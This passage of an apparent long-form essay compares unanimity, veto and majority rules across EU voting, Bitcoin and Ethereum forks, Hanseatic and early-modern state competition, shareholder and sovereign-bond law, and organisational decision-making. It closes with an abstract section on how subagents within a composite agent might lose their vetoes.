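A brake on majority voting uses members' votes differently from unanimity, though the two rules may look alike. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, study groups that want to adopt a reform only if it harms nobody. Some members may know that it would harm them. Others have no special interest and only an uncertain opinion about whether it would work. Under unanimity, members express either objection with the same "no" vote, and one such vote defeats the proposal.

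The three economists propose giving each member three choices: yes, no and veto. One veto defeats the proposal, and otherwise the majority decides.

Suppose the landlord offers the flat a free second-hand washing machine. It is equally likely to be sound, which would benefit all three tenants, or faulty, which would cost them just as much in water damage. Each tenant inspects it separately and judges it correctly 70% of the time. If they follow the majority, they make the right choice 78% of the time. If all three must approve and each votes on their own judgment, they accept a sound machine only 34% of the time. They almost always reject a faulty one, but they make the right choice only 66% of the time overall.

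Strategic voting helps a little. Under unanimity, Omar's vote matters only when Ruth and Jen both vote yes. If he thinks the machine is faulty, he may reason that their two opinions outweigh his and vote yes too. But if everyone always did this, a yes vote would carry no information. If all three follow the same strategy, they do best by voting yes about 31% of the time when they think the machine is faulty, which raises their success rate to 68%.

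| Rule | Right decision, if no tenant has a private objection | Can Jen block a machine that would harm only her? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 78% | No |
| Unanimity | 68% | Yes |
| Majority rule with a veto | 78% | Yes |

If the veto is separate from the vote, a tenant who only has doubts about the machine can vote no without blocking it alone. Jen can still veto it if, say, it would have to stand in her bedroom.

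The economists tested the idea in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) and found that majority rule with a veto did better than unanimity, mostly as their theory predicted. They also found that the way they presented the options changed how people voted. This matters because the same three choices can have different labels. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, they call the rule "unanimity with constructive abstention", which suggests the labels yes, abstain and no. A member with mild doubts might choose "no" under either set of labels, but under these labels a "no" would be a veto.

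Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) reports that the researchers advise bodies such as NATO to switch from unanimity to majority voting with a veto, and expect little resistance from members. Nobody has to give up a veto, so this reform avoids the main obstacle to the passerelle clauses. But it does not solve the holdout problem. In the model, members veto a reform because it would harm them, whereas Hungary blocked the loan to get oil, and Orbán could have used an explicit veto for the same purpose.

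### When exceptions become normal

Between 2010 and 2022 the Union adopted five regulations under Article 122, according to Kreilinger. It adopted six more in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025. The increase does not prove abuse, because those years included a war and an energy crisis. But each use gives governments a model for the next, and Merz suggested another within three days. Kreilinger also warns that governments angered by a workaround may retaliate with vetoes elsewhere. Hungary's veto in February fits that pattern, although Orbán gave oil as the reason.

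Emergency powers can be hard to end. In 1939 the Swiss parliament gave the Federal Council full powers for the war, and the Council kept using them after 1945. Citizens forced a vote on a proposal to return to ordinary lawmaking. The Council and parliament opposed it, but it passed in 1949 with less than 51% of the vote. The last wartime decrees lapsed only in the early 1950s.

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers should become harder to keep the longer they last. After a short initial period, a legislature would have to renew them every two months, first by a simple majority, then by 60%, then 70%, and from then on by 80%. This would allow a quick first response but require broad support to keep emergency powers in place for long.

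The final stage would require votes from 22 of the Union's 27 governments. The freeze on Russian assets had 25, so it would have met even that threshold. At the next renewal, six governments could end the freeze by refusing to renew it, compared with one under the old sanctions rule. Six governments could still demand something in return for their votes, but Hungary and Slovakia could not do so on their own.

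## Blockchain upgrades: deadlock and splitting

A blockchain is a record of payments that thousands of computers, called nodes, each store in full. Nobody owns Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, and no formal rule requires everyone's consent to change it. But any group of users can copy the record and carry on under different rules, whereas a government outvoted in the European Union can leave but can't take a copy of the Union with it. Bitcoin's users therefore have to agree almost unanimously if they want to stay together.

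### Who can block a change

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Jen each keep a notebook of who owes whom, and have agreed that no single debt may exceed €50. If Ruth and Omar raise the limit to €100 and write down a debt of €80, Jen can refuse to copy it, and her notebook will then differ from theirs. If they lower the limit to €20, every debt they write down is also valid under Jen's old rule, so she can copy it without changing her rule.

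In Bitcoin, miners compete to solve a computing puzzle, and about every ten minutes one of them wins the right to add a block of payments to the ledger and collect new coins and fees. Each node checks the block against the rules in whatever software its operator has chosen. If it finds two valid chains of blocks, it follows the one with more computing work behind it.

A change that makes the rules stricter, like the €20 limit, is a soft fork, while one that makes previously invalid blocks valid, like the €100 limit, is a hard fork.

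| | Soft fork | Hard fork |
|---|---|---|
| A node whose operator does nothing | Accepts the new blocks | Rejects the new blocks |
| Who can defeat the change | Miners with more than half the computing power | Nobody, but anyone can stay on the old chain |

A soft fork therefore works roughly like majority rule among miners. In a hard fork, every operator has a veto, but it protects only the operator who uses it. Jen can keep the €50 limit in her own notebook, but she can't make Ruth keep it in hers.

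### Bitcoin's block-size dispute

From 2010 Bitcoin limited each block to one megabyte, enough for a few payments a second. By 2015 the blocks were filling up. Some developers and companies wanted larger blocks to keep fees low. Others feared that larger blocks would make nodes too expensive for ordinary people to run, leaving a few companies to check everyone's payments.

Raising the limit required a hard fork. In August 2015 the developers Gavin Andresen and Mike Hearn released Bitcoin XT, a version of the software that would allow eight-megabyte blocks once 75% of recent blocks carried a signal of support. Support never came close to that threshold. Bitcoin Classic, which would have allowed two-megabyte blocks at the same threshold, failed in 2016.

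In December 2015 Pieter Wuille, another developer, presented an upgrade called SegWit. It moved signatures to a part of the block that older nodes do not count toward the size limit. This made room for more payments without breaking the old limit, so the upgrade was a soft fork. Miners could start signalling for it in November 2016. It would take effect if, within a year, 95% of the blocks in a period of 2,016 blocks, about two weeks, carried the signal. Miners who produced 101 of the 2,016 blocks could therefore delay it.

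The developers meant the signal to show that miners were ready to enforce the new rules, not that they approved of them. But miners who wanted larger blocks withheld it, partly to bargain for a hard fork, and in the spring of 2017 only about 30% of blocks carried it. Some miners may also have withheld it to protect a hidden shortcut for solving the mining puzzle. The developer Gregory Maxwell pointed out that SegWit would interfere with this shortcut. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, said it had tested the shortcut but had never used it on the real network.

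In March 2017 a developer using the name Shaolinfry proposed bypassing the miners. From 1 August, nodes running Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP) 148 would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. If enough exchanges and shops ran it, miners who refused to signal would earn coins they could not spend there. Unlike SegWit's supporters, they also risked losing those coins altogether. Ordinary nodes accept both kinds of block and follow the chain with more work, so if the SegWit chain ever pulled ahead, those nodes would drop the other chain and the coins earned on it.

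In May, companies and miners with more than 80% of the computing power agreed in New York on a compromise to activate SegWit first and then carry out a hard fork to two megabytes within six months. Miners carried out the first half through BIP 91, which required them to reject blocks that did not signal for SegWit once 80% of them had agreed. They reached that threshold in July. The remaining miners had to signal or lose their rewards, so signalling soon passed 95%, and SegWit took effect on 24 August.

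The miners had thus used an 80% quota to override a 95% one, much as California's voters used a simple majority to lower a two-thirds requirement. Historians can't easily separate the effect of the users' threat from that of the New York compromise, but the threat explains why the miners hurried to finish before 1 August.

Some supporters of larger blocks did not wait for the second half of the compromise. On 1 August they copied the ledger and started Bitcoin Cash, with eight-megabyte blocks. Everyone who owned a bitcoin now owned a Bitcoin Cash coin as well. In November the compromise's organisers cancelled the hard fork for lack of support, which proved the sceptics right. The miners had already made their concession and could not force the other side to make its own. Bitcoin Cash users later disagreed too, and their network split in November 2018.

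### Ethereum reverses a theft

Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, split over one transaction. In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of its currency, ether, into the DAO, an investment fund managed by a program. On 17 June somebody exploited a flaw in the program to take about 3.6 million ether. The program's rules kept the thief from withdrawing it for several weeks.

Developers planned a soft fork to freeze the ether but dropped the plan after researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. They then wrote a hard fork that would move the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Under a unanimity rule, the thief would have vetoed this. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, 87% favoured the change, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Most miners and companies adopted the hard fork on 20 July.

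The opponents argued that nobody's property is safe on a ledger if a majority can reverse its entries. Buchanan and Tullock's argument for near-unanimity on property rights supports this view, although in this case the property was stolen. The opponents kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic. It might have died out, but within days an exchange began trading its coins, which gave miners a reason to work on it. Ethereum also adjusted the difficulty of its mining puzzle after every block, so a few miners could keep adding blocks to the old chain.

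Fear of another split later blocked a proposal to release money frozen by accident. In November 2017 a user had accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of wallets depended on, freezing about 514,000 ether. The proposal lost an informal vote the following April, and the developers did not pursue it.

Ethereum's developers had also built in a penalty for not upgrading. Until 2022, the software contained a "difficulty bomb" that would gradually make mining so hard that the chain nearly stopped. Upgrades kept postponing it. The reversion point for an operator who rejected an upgrade therefore got worse over time, and people who wanted to keep the old rules had to agree on their own hard fork to remove the bomb.

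### Upgrades by binding vote

Tezos, a blockchain that began in 2018, has a voting procedure for changing its own rules. Participants vote in proportion to the coins they hold or represent, and a proposal needs a quorum and 80% approval, not counting abstentions. If it passes, the nodes switch to the new rules automatically. By late 2025 Tezos had adopted nearly twenty upgrades this way. Voters rejected the Oxford proposal in 2023 and accepted a revised version a few months later.

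Those who lose a Tezos vote can still copy the ledger and start a separate chain, as they can in Bitcoin. But an operator who does nothing stays on the old rules in a Bitcoin hard fork, whereas in Tezos the operator moves to the new ones. Tezos dissenters have to write their own software and persuade others to run it, while everyone else can expect to end up together on the chain that adopts the winning proposal.

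In *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to binding votes because few people take part, those with the most coins have the most power, and votes are cheap to buy. A small bribe can be worth more to a small holder than voting against a bad decision, because his vote is so unlikely to change the result. In Poland a briber needed only one deputy, but that deputy knew his vote would decide the matter. Buterin preferred to let developers, users and coin holders each signal their views, with no single signal binding. This protects users against a purchased vote but leaves them to guess what the others will do.

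### When leaving pays

Suppose a network is worth €100 a year to each user when everyone is on it, and proportionally less when it has fewer users. A minority that makes up a share *d* of the users wants different rules, which would be worth *g* euros a year to each of them. If they leave together, each gets 100*d* + *g* instead of 100. Leaving therefore pays if

*g* > 100(1 − *d*)

| Share that leaves | Leaving pays if the new rules are worth more than | Loss to each user who stays | The split benefits users overall only above |
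|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €99 | €1 | €198 |
| 10% | €90 | €10 | €180 |
| 30% | €70 | €30 | €140 |
| 50% | €50 | €50 | €100 |

The last column is twice the second because each side loses contact with the other and the two sides' total losses are equal. The leavers consider only their own loss. If 30% of users value the new rules at €100 each, they each gain €30 by leaving, and each of the other users loses €30. The majority could persuade them to stay by paying about €13 per majority member. But a blockchain has nobody to collect the money, and users who never intended to leave could claim that they did.

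The model assumes that the minority moves together. Someone who leaves alone gets the new rules but has nobody to trade with, so a group that would gain from leaving may never do so. Bruno Biais and colleagues found in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (2019) that miners face a coordination game of this kind, in which both a single chain and a lasting split can be stable. Bitcoin Cash's founders announced a date in advance so that their supporters could leave together.

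Leaving is also less final than the formula suggests. A holder gets coins on both chains and can wait to see which does better, whereas a miner has to choose which chain each machine will mine.

In late 2017 a Bitcoin Cash coin briefly traded above a fifth of the price of a bitcoin, but by the end of 2024 it was worth less than 1% of one. An Ethereum Classic coin was by then worth less than 1% of an ether. These prices fit the idea that a network's value depends on its size, although the larger networks also kept the familiar names and most of the developers. The prices are weak evidence of which rules were better, because Bitcoin's larger side had kept the old block limit and Ethereum's larger side had rewritten its ledger. They also reflect traders' expectations rather than users' satisfaction, and nobody knows what an undivided network would have been worth.

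### The 2026 split over stored data

Bitcoin split again in August 2026, this time over the use of its blocks to store images and other files. The miner who includes a file gets the fee, but every node has to download it. *BIP 110* (Ohm, 2025) proposed a soft fork that would ban most pieces of data larger than 256 bytes for one year.

Ohm set the signalling threshold at 55% instead of the usual 95%, arguing that the matter was urgent and the rules were temporary. But the threshold affected only how early the rules could start. If miners fell short of it, from early August nodes running the software would reject every block without the signal, and from about September they would enforce the data limits. Miners could stop SegWit by not signalling for a year, but they could not stop BIP 110 from taking effect, at least on the nodes that ran it.

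Most miners ignored the plan. The day after the chains separated, Atack (2026) wrote to the developers' mailing list, in the thread *BIP 110*, to propose marking it as closed. Another developer, Murch, wrote in the thread that just under 2.5% of blocks had signalled, and that the BIP 110 chain had found two blocks while the main chain found 134. A supporter, Greg Tonoski, objected that an estimated 18,000 nodes were enforcing the new rules. That number is weak evidence of support, because one person can run many nodes, and nodes cannot produce blocks.

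Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle only every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. Luke Dashjr's *Draft BIP* estimates that the BIP 110 minority had 0.15% of the earlier computing power, which would have stretched those two weeks to about 25 years. Bitcoin Cash avoided this delay in 2017 by letting its difficulty fall quickly when blocks were slow. The BIP 110 group had to make a hard fork after the fact. It switched to a different puzzle that existing mining machines cannot solve and made the first block about four million times easier to find.

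The two sides disagree about which of them left the network. Dashjr calls the main chain "Spamcoin" and accuses its miners of a hostile hard fork because their blocks broke BIP 110's rules. Murch says the BIP 110 nodes cut themselves off. Murch has the better case, because a node whose operator did nothing accepted blocks whether or not they followed BIP 110's rules, and stayed with the main chain.

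The split also carried a risk for people who wanted no part in it. A payment signed for one chain may also be valid on the other. Anyone could then copy it to the other chain and spend coins the owner meant to keep. Bitcoin Cash had changed its signatures to prevent this, but BIP 110 had no such protection. A commenter on the GitHub discussion *BIP 110* (2026) complained that the proposal's text should have warned users.

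Supporters of BIP 110 threatened to reject other people's blocks, as SegWit's supporters had done. The SegWit campaign began with about 30% of blocks signalling and had the backing of many companies. Such a threat works only if the people whose blocks would be rejected expect to lose something by ignoring it.

### Quantum-resistant signatures

Bitcoin's next upgrade concerns a danger that all its users share. Owners spend coins by signing with a secret key, and a powerful enough quantum computer could work out that key from the matching public key. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said that AI models had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate, widespread threat. Bitcoin fell more than 10% the next day, according to CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026).

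That day nine developers, including Wuille and Murch, made quantum-resistant signatures their top priority. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues (2026) promise draft proposals by the end of January 2027 and say they know of no concrete attack. They leave adoption to Bitcoin's users.

Offering a new kind of signature should cause little conflict, because people who don't want it can ignore it. Deciding what to do with coins that stay under the old kind is harder. Crypto Briefing's *Bitcoin Core developers prioritize post-quantum signature proposals by January* describes one draft, BIP-361, which would retire the old signatures in phases. Owners who did not move their coins in time could become unable to spend them.

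Many of these owners may be dead or have lost their keys, so no procedure can get their consent. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) reports that an estimated 1.1 million coins linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, have exposed public keys. That is more than 5% of all bitcoins. If users do nothing, the first person with a suitable quantum computer can take and sell these coins, which would hurt every other holder. If users freeze them, they override someone's property rights, as Ethereum's users did in 2016. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Shift May Depend on Dormant-Coin Coordination, Goldfeder Says* (2026) reports that Steven Goldfeder, co-founder of the blockchain company behind Arbitrum, thinks good signature methods already exist and dormant coins could make coordination the main difficulty.

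A freeze would be a soft fork, so a majority of miners could enforce it. Opponents could keep the old signatures valid only by splitting off, and thieves could still take the exposed coins on their chain. That makes a lasting split less attractive than it was in the dispute over block size, though some people may care enough about property rights to try.

Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds more bitcoin than any other firm, has said that Bitcoin could wait for the quantum threat to appear and then upgrade in 90 days. Ivezic (2026), in *Michael Saylor's Quantum Claims About Bitcoin, Checked*, disputes this, and past upgrades support him. SegWit took 20 months from presentation to activation. Taproot, a much less controversial upgrade, took nearly two years from its formal draft in January 2020. Developers and miners repaired serious faults within a day in 2010 and 2013, when everyone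 agreed on what the ledger should look like afterwards, but they do not agree about the dormant coins.

### What a group can copy

Anyone can copy a blockchain's ledger for the price of a disk drive and leave the original intact, whereas if Ruth moves out with the washing machine, Omar and Jen no longer have one. The coins also divide without any bargaining, since each holder gets the same number on both chains. When an asset can be copied and divided this way, a minority can have its preferred rules without anyone's consent, and the majority doesn't have to buy off a holdout. The nine American states that replaced the Articles of Confederation could also go ahead without the others, but they could not copy physical assets such as New York's harbour.

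Buchanan and Tullock favoured small units of government partly because people can leave them easily. A fork creates a smaller unit with little effort, but the people who leave cannot copy everything that made the old one valuable. Each mining machine works on one chain at a time, and only one chain can keep the name without confusion.

Many blockchains record tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars. Splitting such a chain causes a further problem, because it duplicates the tokens but not the dollars. When Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022, some miners kept a copy of the old chain running. Circle and Tether, the largest issuers of these tokens, had announced that they would honour only the tokens on the new chain, so the copies on the miners' chain were worthless.

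## Whether competition removes veto-bound states, firms and agents

When a blockchain splits, both groups keep a copy of the ledger, but states and companies mostly compete for things that only one can have, such as a province or a customer. If vetoes slow a group down, a quicker rival may take those things first. Groups with vetoes could then become rare even if none ever agreed to give the veto up.

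Competition can remove veto-bound states, firms and agents only if rivals differ in how readily they decide and slow decisions do enough harm to affect who survives. A small disadvantage can be enough if it lasts. If decisive companies grow by 3% a year and veto-bound ones by 2%, the veto-bound companies' share of the combined business falls from half to 27% in a century. But in any single case, luck with a war, a harvest or an invention can easily hide a difference of one percentage point.

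For competition to remove the veto, groups must also be defeated, or imitate others for fear of defeat, before they would have changed anyway. Suppose that each year 1% of veto-bound companies fail because of the veto, and 3% drop it after an internal quarrel unrelated to competition. Competition will eventually remove only about a quarter of these companies, and the rest will drop the veto after internal quarrels. The veto will disappear unless enough new companies adopt it.

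### City leagues and sovereign states

In the early fourteenth century, kingdoms such as France and England competed with city-states such as Venice and with leagues of trading towns. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt 1994) is about why the kingdoms won. They were not richer at first, and in the mid-fifteenth century Venice's revenue was 60% higher than France's. The most powerful league, the Hanseatic League or Hansa, had 160 to 200 member towns and dominated trade in northern Europe.

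Spruyt argues that kings were better at making their subjects cooperate. French kings cut the number of mints from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century. The Hansa's towns never agreed on a common currency or common weights and measures, partly because each town could profit from manipulating its own. Some towns also stayed out of the league's wars.

A king could commit his subjects to a treaty, whereas the Hansa negotiated as a league and each town then chose whether to ratify. The Prussian towns refused to sign a peace with England in 1437, yet the league insisted that they should enjoy the treaty's benefits. When English negotiators later asked for a list of member towns, the league refused, fearing that England would make separate deals with them. Rulers came to prefer partners who could speak for all their people. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise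 the league but accepted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as cities in their own right.

The Hansa is an imperfect test of unanimity. A town that disliked the treaty of 1437 could stay out of it, but had no veto to stop the others from making peace. The league suffered because it could not bind its members. A unanimity rule with binding decisions might have given it fewer but more reliable treaties, since every town would have agreed to each one.

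The Swabian League, a group of southern German towns, came closer to a true veto. Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) reports that its army needed the consent of some forty commissioners to manoeuvre. An army in the field cannot postpone a disputed decision until the next meeting, and the paper gives the consent requirement as part of the reason a smaller force defeated the League at Döffingen in 1388.

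The Hansa declined slowly under competition, and Spruyt finds no decisive military defeat behind its decline. Towns gradually left for the protection of territorial rulers or became independent states, and the league held its last general assembly in 1669. It had time to reform. Spruyt's book *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* describes attempts to copy more successful institutions, including a plan for a tighter union, but each town still had its own reasons to avoid central control.

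The Dutch Republic does not fit this account well. Its provinces held vetoes, and it had only about 1.5 million people, as many as Venice, yet it was a leading power of the seventeenth century. Spruyt attributes this to the dominance of Amsterdam, which supplied much of the revenue and in effect ran the country, but adds that the lack of a central government eventually hurt the Dutch. Still, the Republic lasted two centuries among powerful and hostile neighbours.

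### When money began to win wars

Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, suggest why divided states could survive for so long and then fall behind. In their model, when money has little effect on who wins a war, a poor ruler has a fair chance of beating a rich one, so the rich ruler risks building a tax system that somebody else will capture. Once cannon, modern fortresses and standing armies make war expensive, revenue becomes decisive and centralising becomes worthwhile.

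A study of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 found that before 1650, the side with more revenue won less than half the time. After 1650 it won consistently more often, and its chances rose with the size of its advantage. Tax revenue per person in England, measured against urban wages, rose tenfold between 1500 and 1780. Poland, where the Sejm's unanimity rule blocked reform, had half of England's total revenue in 1500 and 5% of it in 1780.

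In the model, competition can also discourage reform. A ruler who would have to buy off or fight many local lords may see no chance of catching up and stop trying. The share of states whose tax pressure fell from one half-century to the next rose after 1650, from zero to 12.5% among cohesive states and from 12.5% to 33% among divided ones. If this is right, veto-bound states are more likely to lose to decisive ones than to copy them.

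The evidence fits the model but doesn't settle the matter. Gennaioli and Voth looked for correlations, not causes. Their estimate for the years before 1650 relies on only 38 battles, so the contrast with the later period is imprecise. They also measured division by a country's area, its ethnic mix and the number of states on its territory in 1300. A country's size and ethnic mix may not reflect whether its government can act decisively or everybody has a veto.

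The winners also had vetoes. Gennaioli and Voth cite research by Mark Dincecco, who found that governments under constitutional limits collected more tax between 1650 and 1913 than either fragmented or absolutist ones. England's king could not raise a new tax without Parliament, but Parliament decided by majority and its decision bound the whole country. States with a few collective vetoes seem to have fared better in war than states with hundreds of individual ones.

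Abramson doubts that war removed small states before the French Revolution. He mapped European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that the typical state became smaller and that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Among states that had lasted a century, fairly large ones were about a third less likely than fairly small ones to survive the next period.

In *War Did Make States* (2023), Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues matched border changes from 1490 to 1790 to the wars of the time. They found that the great powers gained much of their territory by fighting. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime but less likely to do so in peacetime, when many states ended through dynastic unions. Cederman and colleagues still found little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest.

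Both studies measure size, which is a poor guide to decisiveness, but they show that defeat removed states unevenly. Between 800 and 1850, European states with at least one city lasted less than a century on average, according to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*. But when two kingdoms merged because their rulers' children married, the merger had little to do with how well either one made decisions.

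### How shareholders lost their veto

Companies can change their rules without first being defeated by a rival. In nineteenth-century America, courts treated a company's charter as a contract among the state and all the shareholders, so important mergers generally needed every shareholder's consent. In *The Exit Theory of Judicial Appraisal* (2023), Carney and Sharfman trace how this requirement ended.

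In *Lauman v. Lebanon Valley Railroad*, a Pennsylvania case of 1858, a shareholder objected to a merger between his unfinished railroad and a larger one. The court asked whether one member could hold all the others to "an unprofitable and impracticable enterprise". It allowed the merger if the company paid him for his shares, and it made the company first put up security worth twice their market value. States later passed laws that let a majority approve mergers, and many gave dissenters appraisal rights, which let them demand payment at a value set by a court or by appraisers.

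Appraisal keeps part of a veto's protection and removes the holdout's power. Ruth and Omar would owe Jen €100 for her loss on the washing machine, but she could no longer ask for €250. Manning (1962) argued in *The Shareholder's Appraisal Remedy* that these laws did more for the majority than for the minority they were supposed to protect, because judges were more willing to let a deal proceed when the objector could take the money and leave. By then, 52 of the 53 corporation statutes in American states and territories provided for appraisal.

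The change created its own problems. Carney's *Fundamental Corporate Changes, Minority Shareholders, and Business Purposes* (1980) points out that a majority able to approve a merger can also use one to squeeze out the minority on terms that favour the majority. Carney and Sharfman complain that judges' valuations have become hard to predict, which encourages lawsuits. Litigation expenses have therefore replaced some of the expense of bargaining.

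It is unclear whether competition between companies ended the shareholder veto. If the veto had been ruinous, founders of new companies should have been the first to drop it. Carney and Sharfman observe that founders could have asked for charters with majority rule and a paid exit for dissenters, but apparently did not, and that the courts moved first. Competition between the states that wrote company law may have mattered more. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, took its corporation law from New Jersey.

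Delaware corporate law still requires a unanimous shareholder vote to approve a gift or waste of a company's assets, although a majority of all outstanding shares is enough to liquidate the company (*The Hidden Logic of Shareholder Democracy*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). Without the unanimity requirement, a majority could give the company's assets to itself.

### Owners who want the same thing

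In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why investors own most large companies, when workers, customers or suppliers could own them instead. Part of his answer is that investors mostly want the same thing, a higher return, while other owners have more to disagree about. If workers own a firm with two factories and one has to close, the workers at each factory will want the other one to close.

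Worker ownership has done best where the owners do similar jobs. Lawyers commonly own their firms, and in many firms the partners share profits equally or by seniority. In the plywood cooperatives of the American Northwest, members usually earned the same rate of pay whatever their task. Hansmann thought this similarity kept the cost of collective decisions low enough for the firms to compete.

His evidence concerns like-minded owners more than voting rules, because the firms he compares mostly decide by majority. It suggests that competition can put firms with divided owners at a disadvantage even where nobody has a veto. It also suggests that a veto could last in small firms whose members seldom disagree. Partnerships traditionally required every partner's consent to admit a new one, and a firm of five similar partners can probably keep that rule without serious harm.

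Hansmann inferred that a form of ownership is cheap to run partly from its long survival in an industry. This reasoning risks being circular, because it assumes that competition has already removed the expensive forms. Spruyt warns historians against the same mistake of explaining an institution by the function it now performs. Law firms also need little capital, so their lawyers can own them without risking much money, whereas a steelworker would have to put a lifetime's savings into a single plant.

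### Bonds that no longer need every holder

Government bonds come closer to a direct test because unanimity and majority rules existed side by side. When a country cannot pay its debts, it asks its bondholders to accept less. Bonds issued under New York law usually required every holder to consent to a change in payment, while many issued under English law had a collective action clause, which let a large majority bind the rest. Investors bought both kinds for decades, and the unanimity rule remained in use.

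The unanimity rule in sovereign bonds gave way quickly once governments took up the matter. The International Monetary Fund had proposed a kind of bankruptcy procedure for countries, which many borrowers and investors disliked, and the United States Treasury was pressing for majority clauses instead. In 2003 Mexico issued a bond under New York law that let holders of 75% of the debt change its payment terms. Most other borrowers soon copied Mexico, though political pressure seems to have started the change.

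The economists Barry Eichengreen and Ashoka Mody had found a possible reason why the market had not adopted collective action clauses on its own. In *Do Collective Action Clauses Raise Borrowing Costs?* (2004), they reported that the clauses lowered borrowing costs for more creditworthy countries but, if anything, raised them for less creditworthy ones. Lenders may charge a weak borrower less if its contract is hard to change, because the borrower will then find it harder to escape its debts.

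A holdout could cause severe harm. About 93% of the holders of Argentina's defaulted debt accepted new bonds in 2005 and 2010. Some of the rest won court orders that pushed the country into another default in 2014. Argentina paid them in 2016.

Holdouts can still block a restructuring under a 75% clause if each series of bonds votes separately. An investor can block the restructuring of a $200 million series by buying slightly more than $50 million of it. In 2012, holdouts did this in about half the Greek series issued under foreign law, and Greece went on paying them in full. Clauses introduced in 2014 therefore let a country count the votes of several series together. An investor would need more than $5 billion of the bonds to block a combined vote on $20 billion of debt.

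### When an extra approval is worth having

Minority shareholders and lenders to a weak government both have reason to fear a bad decision more than a missed opportunity. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations by the mistakes they make. An organisation that needs several people to approve a project accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

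Suppose three reviewers judge each project independently. Each approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and half of all projects are good. A good project gains 1. The table shows the average result per project considered, first if a bad project loses 1 and then if it loses 3.

| Approvals needed | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Result if a bad project loses 1 | Result if it loses 3 |
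|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 65.7% | 0.171 | −0.486 |
| Two (majority) | 97.2% | 21.6% | **0.378** | 0.162 |
| Three (unanimity) | 72.9% | 2.7% | 0.351 | **0.324** |

Majority rule does slightly better when gains and losses are equal. Unanimity does better once a bad project loses more than about 1.3 times what a good one gains. When a bad project loses three times what a good one gains, unanimity earns twice as much as majority rule, so it would still do better if each decision took almost twice as long. At that ratio, majority rule does better if more than 70% of projects are good.

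Averages understate the value of caution when one mistake can destroy the organisation. If approving any bad project would destroy a company, its chance of surviving ten proposals is 32% under majority rule and 87% under unanimity. Among many such companies, most survivors would have vetoes, even if those using majority rule earned higher profits until they failed.

So competition favours decisive groups only where opportunities pass quickly, most proposals are sound and a group can recover from its errors. The reviewers in this example share a goal and report what they think. If their interests differed, unanimity would lead to holdouts as well as caution, and its results would be worse than the table suggests.

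### Contract, selection and takeover

A composite agent could lose its vetoes in the same ways states and companies have. Its parts may sign a contract that removes them, rivals without vetoes may replace it, or one part may seize control. These routes differ in who must agree and what kind of agent results.

| Route | Who has to agree | Do all the parts gain? | What the agent does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
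| Contract | Every part | Yes, as each sees it beforehand | Maximizes a weighted sum of the parts' utilities |
| Selection | Nobody | Not necessarily | Whatever outlasts or outscores its rivals |
| Takeover | Only the part that takes over | No | Maximizes that part's utility |

Wentworth and Lorell's argument for the contract depends on gains that all the parts can share. *Why Not Subagents?* adds that an outsider could earn a fee by arranging the contract. Economists generally deny that real markets behave like a single agent, so if this argument is right, outsiders should be able to make money by drawing up the missing contracts. If nobody is doing so, the gains may be too small to cover the cost of negotiating.

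Selection could work even if John and David are myopic, because neither has to see those gains. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that a designer, or a process such as evolution, could settle their preferences beforehand. Gradient descent, the method that trains most modern AI systems by making many small adjustments, each meant to improve a score, could do the same. But the result need not suit both of them. If the score reflects only David's preferences, training will gradually remove John's veto and give him nothing in return.

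A takeover produces the clearest utility function. If David takes over the pizza order, the group will always choose anchovy over pepperoni and pepperoni over mushroom. John, who likes anchovy least of the three toppings, would have vetoed that arrangement. So even if an agent behaves like a single utility maximizer, that does not show that its parts gained by merging.

### Decisive groups without a utility function

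Most of the organisations that replaced unanimity adopted some kind of voting rather than a single set of preferences. Majority rule makes a group decisive, since an odd number of members who each favour one of two options will always choose between them, but it doesn't guarantee that the group's choices are consistent. No utility function can represent a Condorcet cycle, such as the flat's cycle over its three appliances, because each appliance would need a higher number than the next, and the last a higher number than the first.

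Majority rule can fail even without a cycle. Suppose the flat's three tenants, Ruth, Omar and Jen, will receive one of three equally likely offers. Each offer pays a different tenant €10 and costs the other two €1 each. Whichever offer arrives, two tenants will vote to refuse it. But if they vote beforehand on whether to accept whatever comes, all three will say yes, because each gains €2.67 on average.

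The flat then prefers refusal to each offer, but prefers a random draw from those offers to refusal. No expected-utility maximizer can have both preferences, because if it prefers refusal to every possible result of a lottery, it must also prefer refusal to the lottery.

A group that beats a veto-bound rival may therefore be open to exploitation that the rival could have resisted. For example, an outsider could charge the group a fee for each exchange in a cycle. Whether competition then pushes a decisive group towards consistency depends on whether anyone can exploit the group.

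### What would push an agent further

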